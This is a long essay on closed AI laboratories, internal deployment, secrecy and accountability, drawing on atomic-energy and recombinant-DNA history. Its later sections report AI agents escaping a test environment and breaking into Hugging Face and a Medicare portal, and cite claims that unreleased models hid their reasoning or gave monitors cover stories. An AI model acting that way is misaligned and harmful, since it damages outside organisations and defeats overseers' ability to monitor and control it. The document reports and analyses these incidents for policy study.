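# Closed private AI laboratories: public accountability and who bears the risks

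## What a closed AI laboratory is and what outsiders can see

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are computer programs that gain their abilities through training on very large amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

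A closed laboratory is a private research organisation that decides for itself what outsiders learn about its models, tests and incidents. People in the field also use "closed" more narrowly, for a developer that does not release its models' weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. A developer can be closed in the first sense but not the second. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of their flagship models, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave them an average of 30 points out of 100 for transparency.

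Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Engineers may have the model write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor, and this can start well before a launch. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

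Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access limits that a company uses to stop a model from causing harm. The public version of a model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, filters screen the content, and customers must follow usage rules. Safeguards are often looser inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that researchers there often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, the company accepts more risk in return for better performance. An internal model may also be able to do things that customers' versions cannot, such as access private code or launch training runs.

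### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about which models count as internally deployed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that performs privileged tasks inside the laboratory, even if the company also sells it. They argue that a test of exclusivity would leave out models that do safety-critical work in house but are also on the market. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure: AI research itself, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems.

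Read plainly, Kwon and Casper's definition leaves out Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic's engineers use, because Anthropic also sells it and so does not have exclusive use of it. Yet their paper opens with Claude Code, configured to reach a company's private code. Stix and colleagues' account of a "system" partly resolves this conflict. They count prompts and databases as parts of a system along with the weights, so a public model with private connections is a system that only the company has. The definition still leaves out the ordinary commercial version when it does privileged work.

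The definition that Charnock and colleagues prefer also leaves out some uses of models that a company keeps to itself. Suppose a company has such a model study users' behaviour to make a product more engrossing, a use that Kwon and Casper worry about. That work probably does not qualify as privileged, because it shapes a product rather than AI research. Nor would a staff mathematician's use of an unreleased model to attack a famous conjecture. The broad sense covers these cases because it includes any work inside the company by any model. A reporting duty would therefore apply to different models depending on which definition its drafters chose.

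### What outsiders can observe

When a laboratory releases a model, people outside the laboratory can observe it. Kwon and Casper compare the signals that reach regulators and the public with and without release. Charnock and colleagues and Wan and colleagues add detail on outside testing and usage data.

| What an outsider may want to know | Released model | Model in internal use only |
|---|---|---|
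| Does it exist? | The launch makes it public | Nobody outside knows unless the company discloses it, an employee talks or an incident exposes it |
| What can it do? | Customers and independent researchers can try it, and the company usually publishes test results | The company has its own tests; some outside evaluators get access by agreement |
| Which safeguards does it have? | Outsiders can probe its refusals and filters | Outsiders cannot probe it, and it often has fewer |
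| What do people use it for? | Customers know their own use; companies publish little about the whole | The company knows, and chooses what to summarise |
| When does it change? | Customers need stable versions, so changes tend to come in distinct releases | It can change continuously, with no natural checkpoint |
| What has gone wrong? | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors may notice | The company may notice; others learn of it if the harm reaches them |
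| What pressure follows? | Public criticism, to which companies often respond with improvements | None from outside while the problem stays hidden |

The middle column shows only partial openness. Wan and colleagues found, for example, that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. A model trained on the test questions will look better than it is. An outsider with a subscription can at least write new questions and try them on a released model, but outsiders must rely on the published score, if there is one, for an internal model.

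### Accountability without a known object

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

In AI, the actor is the laboratory or its executives. The forum may be a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee or, in a looser sense, the press and the public. The account is what the laboratory tells the forum about what it built, how it tested the model and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. The judgment is the forum's finding on whether the laboratory's conduct was good enough. The consequences can include a fine, an order to stop, a lawsuit or the loss of customers.

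If the forum does not know that a model exists, it has no occasion to use its staff and powers to hold the company accountable for that model. Nothing prompts the company to give an account of it. A regulator can always ask in general what a company runs in house, but it cannot ask why a particular model passed a particular test if it has heard of neither. The forum therefore cannot judge the company's conduct regarding the model or impose consequences for it.

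A standing duty to report would partly fix this, since the company would have to give an account without being asked. But the forum would still depend on the company for the report's contents. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel, and they find versions of it in all four American and European frameworks they examine. A company's own board or safety committee can also act as a forum and may know about every model, but the outsiders who bear the risk have no seat on it.

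### METR's argument that danger starts before release

This matters mainly if a model can do harm before the public has it. The best-known argument that it can is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

METR notes that laboratories' safety policies at the time, and much of the work of outside evaluators including METR itself, centred on testing a model before its public launch. That approach suits a car, a toy or a medical device, where the main risk falls on the buyer. But merely possessing a powerful AI model, or using it in house, can create externalities, meaning harms to people who take no part in the activity.

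These harms can arise in several ways. Thieves may steal the weights, or steal the methods and build their own model. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model, working as an agent, may also pursue goals nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to machines outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR thinks this last danger could arise even during training. Testing a model just before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late for the other dangers.

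Training a model is in one respect harder to undo than releasing it. If a company withdraws a model from the public, customers can no longer misuse it, and if its own staff stop using it, the risks of internal use end too. But the weights remain on the company's servers, where they could still be stolen.

METR also argues that a laboratory that develops models in secret and announces them only on release exposes the public to danger without its knowledge or consent. It concludes that people have a claim to know what measures the laboratory takes, and that independent experts should examine those measures. METR does not ask for everything to be public, and it concedes that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft. It wants laboratories to keep testing models before release, but also to test them earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to monitor what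 happens inside the laboratory.

The argument was largely conceptual when METR made it, and METR named no case in which an unreleased model had harmed an outsider. Such cases occurred in 2026. They involved agents that went beyond what their developers intended, so they support that part of the argument but add little evidence about theft or disloyal employees. METR can also see more now than it could then. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in early 2026. The companies granted this access voluntarily, and it gave METR no general right to inspect their models.

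### The gap in late 2026

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, described the state of internal safeguards at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). Chan said models inside the laboratories had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that companies had not put internal safeguards in place. He also doubted whether the evaluations that laboratories publish before releasing a model reflect the conditions in which they have used it.

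OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left safeguards off in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and automatic filters of the public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. I would not generalize far from these admissions, because they concern evaluations and not the companies' everyday work.

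 Chan was careful too: he called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents and did not tie them to a specific one.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, made the broader claim that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have put on sale, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to them, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a cover story to the people monitoring it. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources also described a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier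 models to the public and use them only internally.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that the gap exists. Her report is still hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous, some of them work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could be a few dozen people or a majority. It also contains no measurements, so anyone who wanted to check how much stronger the internal models are would have to ask the companies.

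Mathematics offers firmer evidence, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that helped to find it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, and the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate verification, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute,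 which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The checkers certified the theorem but nothing about the model. Mills attributes the result to an unreleased "research" version of Claude, but Alpöge's announcement did not say which version he had used, as IBTimes Australia noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November and then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, since the company was about to go public. For five days, outsiders had no sign of what the model could do.

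Mills also credits an unreleased OpenAI model with helping to prove hundreds of mathematical results. The Next Web reported that OpenAI published these results in 722 manuscripts in October 2026, many of them with Lean proofs, and cautioned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities since 2023, regularly measures how much companies disclose about their released models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover how the model is made, including its data, computing power and cost; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards;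 and 36 cover how it is distributed and used. Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, and can earn one even by stating that they lack a piece of information and naming the supplier that holds it.

The 13 companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) averaged 40.69 points. IBM came top with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group averaging 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

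The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply to the latest figure, partly because the method changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which brought out new information and raised scores. In 2025 they rewrote the criteria. Of the indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, and several became stricter. For example, an earlier indicator gave a point for almost any description of what a model can do, while its replacement gives one only for describing the abilities the developer specifically trained for.

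The harder test does not fully explain the lower scores. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. All nine prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, after Anthropic and Mistral stopped. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, so it disclosed less on these points whatever the criteria. Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025, with OpenAI down 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while IBM and Writer scored higher on the same stricter test. This looks to me like a real decline in transparency at several large developers, though its size is uncertain.

 

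The index covers little about internal deployment. Wan and colleagues scored each company on a flagship model it had already released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and left out developers that had released nothing in 2025. A few indicators cover internal practices, including how the company divides computing power between teams, whether some body reviews a model before launch, and whether the company has published a policy to protect whistleblowers. An unreleased model gets no score, however capable it is, so laboratories' scores might not change if they kept their best models for themselves.

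## Why laboratories keep secrets, and how earlier ones came under public rules

A laboratory may have good reasons to keep a model, or facts about it, from outsiders. Companies tend to cite competition and safety together, but these reasons apply to different information, and companies also have motives they seldom mention. It is important to distinguish five reasons for secrecy: commercial advantage, protection against theft, the danger of publishing the knowledge itself, legal exposure and embarrassment.

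### Five reasons for secrecy

A company that spends years and a great deal of money on a model does not want competitors to copy the design for free. Commercial advantage therefore justifies withholding the model's architecture, the training methods, the selection of data and the plans for future products. The company keeps these from the public only because rivals can read whatever the public reads. It can share them with a regulator whose staff must keep them confidential and still keep its advantage, unless the regulator leaks. The justification also expires once competitors have matched the model, because the design then has little commercial value, although a company may fairly object that an old design gives clues to the next one. Competition does not explain why a company would withhold news of an accident, except for the parts that reveal how the model works.

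Protecting against theft requires keeping less information secret, but the company must guard it more strictly. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and can strip out the model's safeguards. The company should keep the weights, and the details of how it protects them, from nearly everyone, including most of its own staff. A regulator rarely needs a copy because it can test the model on the company's machines. This secrecy should last as long as stolen weights would be valuable or dangerous, roughly until anyone can download an equally good model. As METR concedes, hiding a model's existence also gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have not heard of. That is a reason not to announce the model publicly, but a weaker reason not to tell a few officials in confidence.

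Some knowledge can help an attacker even without a theft, such as a reliable way around a model's filters or a detailed record of a test in which a model helped to design a pathogen. A laboratory can withhold such details from the public and still publish the conclusion, for instance that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a weapon. Government specialists in these weapons need the details more than anyone. How long the secrecy should last depends on whether someone can fix the problem. Under a practice called responsible disclosure, computer-security researchers keep quiet about a flaw until the maker has repaired it, and then they publish. Where no repair is possible, secrecy helps only until others make the same discovery.

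Fear of lawsuits is harder to defend as a reason for secrecy. Developers train language models on text from the web, which probably includes copyrighted work, and a company that lists its sources gives evidence to people who might sue. Vincent reports in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that some observers suspected this motive when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training data in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that training data is technology and that the company withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to withhold information from claimants, courts and regulators for as long as anyone could bring a case. This is a poor justification for secrecy, because the company may have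 wronged some of the people it withholds the information from. The law lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but this protection does not cover the underlying facts.

A company with a bad test result or an ignored warning would like to hide it permanently from everyone, especially the regulator, to avoid embarrassment. No company gives this as its reason, and it doesn't justify withholding anything from anyone. Outsiders find the motive hard to detect because one document can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing fact, and the company can cite only the trade secret when it refuses to release the document. Some practices expose the motive, such as agreements that stop departing employees from criticising the company, because these protect its reputation whether or not the criticism would reveal anything technical.

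None of these reasons justifies hiding a model's existence, dangerous abilities or accidents from a regulator that can keep a secret. The risk of theft comes closest, because every extra person who knows about a model is another possible leak. A government that demands this information therefore has to protect it well.

### OpenAI's move from openness to closure

AI researchers traditionally shared their work. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the field, describes how researchers publish a paper at a conference and put the code and the trained model online, so that others can check the result and build on it. Shevlane argues that what they share is also working software, which anyone who downloads it can put to other uses. Researchers release it under the rules for scientific evidence, which include no test of whether it is safe.

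OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research company with no need to make money for investors. It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, to share any patents with the world and to collaborate freely with other institutions. Elon Musk, one of its two chairs, also presented openness as a safety measure. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have it alone. The promise was easy to make at the time because the founders had no commercial secrets to protect. Sam Altman, the other chair and later chief executive, recalled ten years on in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that they had no product, no revenue and no plan for either.

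The first departure came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model's weights, training code and dataset, and release only a much smaller version and a technical paper. The company's stated reason was that people might use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It also quoted its 2018 charter, which had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

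The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, responded within weeks. It criticized OpenAI for publishing a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment, and for showing the full model to a few journalists while refusing it to academics who could have studied those risks. It did not claim that withholding the model was necessarily wrong. OpenAI had compared its decision to responsible disclosure, in which a researcher publishes a software flaw after its maker repairs it. EFF rejected the comparison because no single body could repair society's exposure to fake text, and because OpenAI had set no date for release. It also warned that other private laboratories might follow OpenAI's example and publish less. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and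 that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people would misuse released models.

OpenAI responded to part of the criticism in May 2019 by adopting what it called staged release. It published a larger version, gave the two largest to selected partners for study, and planned to publish those too if the evidence was reassuring. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Nine months after the first announcement, OpenAI released the full model's weights and code. Its partners had found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, and that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

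This outcome does not show who was right in February, because the absence of misuse might mean either that the danger was never serious or that the delay helped. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The replications show that one company can keep such knowledge scarce only briefly when others have the means to rediscover it. Altman told Stratechery in 2025 that he regretted some of the announcement's language and understood why people had called it fear-mongering, but he defended the intentions behind it.

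GPT-3 followed in 2020, and this time OpenAI sold access to the model. It had set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and taken investment from Microsoft. It kept GPT-3 on its own servers, and customers used an interface to send text to the model and get text back, without ever holding the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement. Sales would help pay for its research. The model was too expensive for most organisations to run, so an interface would make it available to smaller ones. And the company could cut off people who misused the model, which it could not do if they had downloaded it.

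Press reaction focused on OpenAI's commercial plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. TechTalks saw clear signs that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company. In September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

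The argument about control is stronger than these reactions might suggest. In a submission to the American government, OpenAI (2024) described how it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. Had the company published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not monitor them. This is the company's own account of its success, but it is clear how keeping the weights private would help. The argument justifies keeping the weights on the company's servers, but not withholding test results or a description of the training data, because nobody can run a model from a description of it.

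In March 2023, OpenAI withheld the description too. It said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it would give no further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told Vincent in an interview that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He also said of the earlier policy of openness, "We were wrong." He thought that within a few years everyone would see that publishing such powerful models was unwise.

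Vincent also reported objections. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, which makes tools for exploring data, argued that users could not tell where the model was likely to fail without knowing what it had learned from, and compared it to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs another AI company, accepted OpenAI's right to make a business decision but called it a bad precedent because outside researchers could not suggest fixes if the model went wrong. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected that individual companies should not be making these decisions. She wanted common rules and independent third parties to examine the risks. Sutskever granted that wider study of the models would improve understanding of them, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose.

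In its report, OpenAI partly conceded Whittlestone's position. It planned to share further technical details with third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The company therefore accepted that it could keep details from rivals without keeping them from everyone. But it would choose the advisers itself, and it did not promise to follow their advice.

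The public also learned of GPT-4 late. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI finished training it in about August 2022, some seven months before announcing it, and that nobody outside the company knew of it that autumn, when OpenAI was preparing to launch ChatGPT on an older model. He also agreed with his interviewer that GPT-4 first appeared in Microsoft's New Bing search engine, a couple of months after ChatGPT, so members of the public were using the model before OpenAI told them what it was.

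Competition later gave OpenAI a reason to be more open. In early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attracted worldwide attention with a free model that showed users its written reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in its own models. Altman then said on Reddit that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" over open source, VICE reported, but he added that some colleagues disagreed and that a change was not the company's highest priority. He told Stratechery that hiding the reasoning had left room for a rival. Fortune (2025) noted, however, that OpenAI could not release an open model that competed with the ones it sold.

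Over these years OpenAI's main stated reason for secrecy moved from misuse to a mixture of misuse and revenue, and then to competition, with safety second. Critics believe safety was a cover for business. The record also fits a more charitable explanation, that the models became more dangerous and more valuable at the same time. Either way, OpenAI decided at each step what to withhold, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it. The low disclosure that Wan and colleagues measured in 2025 resembles what EFF had feared in 2019, although commercial incentives could have produced it without GPT-2's example.

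### Atomic research and the Act of 1946

Scientists in two other fields also decided among themselves at first what to withhold, and legislators later took over part of the decision. Aidinoff and Kaiser compare both cases with AI in *We’ve Been Here Before*.

In spring 1939, months after chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that a uranium nucleus can split, the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject because he feared it could lead to a new kind of weapon. Some refused, since a scientist who does not publish may lose the credit for a discovery. Szilard then proposed that journals accept such papers, record who had found what, and delay printing until it was safe. Some journals agreed, but nobody could enforce the scheme. The secrecy also alerted Igor Kurchatov, a physicist in Leningrad. He noticed that papers on fission were vanishing from a leading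 American journal, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Soviet officials harder to act. A laboratory that suddenly goes quiet about one line of AI research could alert its rivals in the same way.

The American government took control of nuclear research in June 1942, when it set up the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Officials investigated the researchers' backgrounds and limited what each person knew. After the war, Congress turned these practices into law with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The Act made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning they were classified from the moment anyone produced them until officials reviewed and released them. It also gave the government a monopoly over the materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion, which effectively shut private companies out of nuclear power. Congress put a new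 civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of the programme.

The same Act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, and required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". In Bovens's terms, the Commission was an actor answerable to a forum, even though neither could tell the public much about their exchanges. This arrangement is evidence against the claim that a technology can be too sensitive for elected representatives to supervise. It limited the technical secrets to a small group but gave that group a right to information whether or not the Commission wanted to share it.

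Public control did not stop officials from misusing secrecy. The FBI and a congressional committee on "un-American activities" used selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies to smear members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had lobbied for civilian control. Lawyers for the accused often could not see the relevant documents because officials said that national security forbade it. Aidinoff and Kaiser add that classification strained relations with Britain and did little to stop the Soviet Union, which built its own bomb within a few years with some help from spies. They suggest that excessive secrecy may even have sped up the arms race, but this is harder to establish because nobody can observe how fast the Soviet programme would have moved otherwise. The treatment of the scientists is the clearer warning for AI. A public owner may hide embarrassing facts and punish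 critics just as a private one may, and it can use the criminal law to do so.

The Act offers little guidance on supervising private laboratories, because it kept private companies out. Congress relaxed the government's monopoly in 1954 to encourage them, with mixed results. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb project and was the only customer for its main product. AI companies own their models and sell them to millions of people, so a government that wanted the same position would have to take over the laboratories or build its own. Inspectors can also count and guard uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The specialised chips used for training are more like uranium, but companies need them for many harmless purposes.

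### Recombinant DNA, Asilomar and the Cambridge ordinance

Recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, began in universities and later came under rules that also covered companies. By spring 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues worried that the technique might make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or put cancer-causing genes into harmless microbes. Unlike the bomb, the research needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories. Berg's group published a letter in three leading journals asking scientists to suspend certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Scientists largely complied, though the request went further than Szilard's, which had been only to stop publishing.

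In February 1975 the group and other researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Almost everyone there was a life scientist. They recommended extending the pause for a time and proposed a scheme that matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment, so that riskier work would need a more secure laboratory. The federal government drew heavily on this scheme for the guidelines it issued in June 1976. These applied to researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. A scientist who broke them could lose a grant, but that penalty could not apply to a company that paid for its own experiments.

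On the evening of the announcement, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research. He argued that the public should take a major role in the debate because all residents stood to be affected. The city set up a review board of local researchers, doctors and other citizens, and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules acceptable to the city council. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn. On some evenings, Harvard and MIT scientists explained their proposed experiments to people outside the field, and on others, supporters of competing safety rules debated one another. The board asked for more than the federal guidelines required, including a permanent five-person biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. In February 1977 the council unanimously adopted an ordinance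 covering all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever paid for it.

The ordinance closed the gap in the federal guidelines because its rules applied to the activity anywhere in the city, however it was funded. An AI laboratory funded by investors and sales is in the same position as a self-funded company in 1976. Conditions on research grants would hardly affect it, but a law on training or using certain models would apply however it raised its money. Timing also helped the council, because most of the city's biotechnology companies came later, as offshoots of the universities, and grew up under the ordinance. Unlike AI companies now, they had no established business to defend against it.

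The research stayed in Cambridge, which became a centre of the biotechnology industry, nicknamed "Genetown". Aidinoff and Kaiser give the public process much of the credit because it built trust. That may be right, but biologists also had other reasons to come to a city with Harvard and MIT. The history shows more securely that strict local rules did not prevent the industry from growing. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, they also conclude that researchers' voluntary pauses have rarely, if ever, been enough. In their account of Asilomar, for example, the scientists' pause provided time and their containment scheme gave officials a draft, but a government had to make the rules binding.

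Geography weakens the comparison with AI. An escaped microbe would have threatened the laboratory's neighbours first, and those neighbours elected the council that wrote the rules. An AI agent can harm a company on another continent whose staff have no vote where the laboratory is. Harvard and MIT also could not easily move, whereas an AI company can train its models in a data centre far from its offices, so a single city would have much less power over it.

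The Cambridge council also knew what research it was regulating. Berg's group had warned of the risks in open journals, and the university scientists told the review board about their experiments before doing them. A council that wanted to question an AI laboratory about an unreleased model would first have to find out that the model existed.

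## How harm reached outsiders in 2026, and when they were told

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computers without permission. The companies were running the models in their own tests as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. The affected organisations found out in different ways. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, an Australian agency received an email twelve weeks later, and Anthropic announced on its website that its models had breached three organisations.

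### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to be isolated, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into some of the machines that run Hugging Face's live service, after inferring that the company might hold solutions to their test. A research prototype OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also took part.

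Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week. On 16 July it publicly disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from end to end, but it did not yet know whose system it was (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI read the news and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their research network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

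The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company still had to rebuild the affected systems, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic experts. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement. In lesser intrusions on other outsiders, the agents used an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

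OpenAI told the victim on the same day it linked its agents to the attack, but its conduct in the preceding weeks is harder to defend. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet when it should not have. After a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company missed these warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

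A rule that made laboratories report attacks on outsiders would probably not have covered the June alert, because the activity behind it was inside OpenAI's own network. No one independent has published a full account of those weeks. OpenAI commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public depends on OpenAI's version of the warnings in May and June and of how the company reacted to them.

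OpenAI later measured how often its model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions it has in ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that the automatic reviewer it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. If OpenAI's own measurements are right, much of the danger came from how it ran the model internally, and a test of the finished product would have understated that danger.

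### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did far less damage but went undisclosed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

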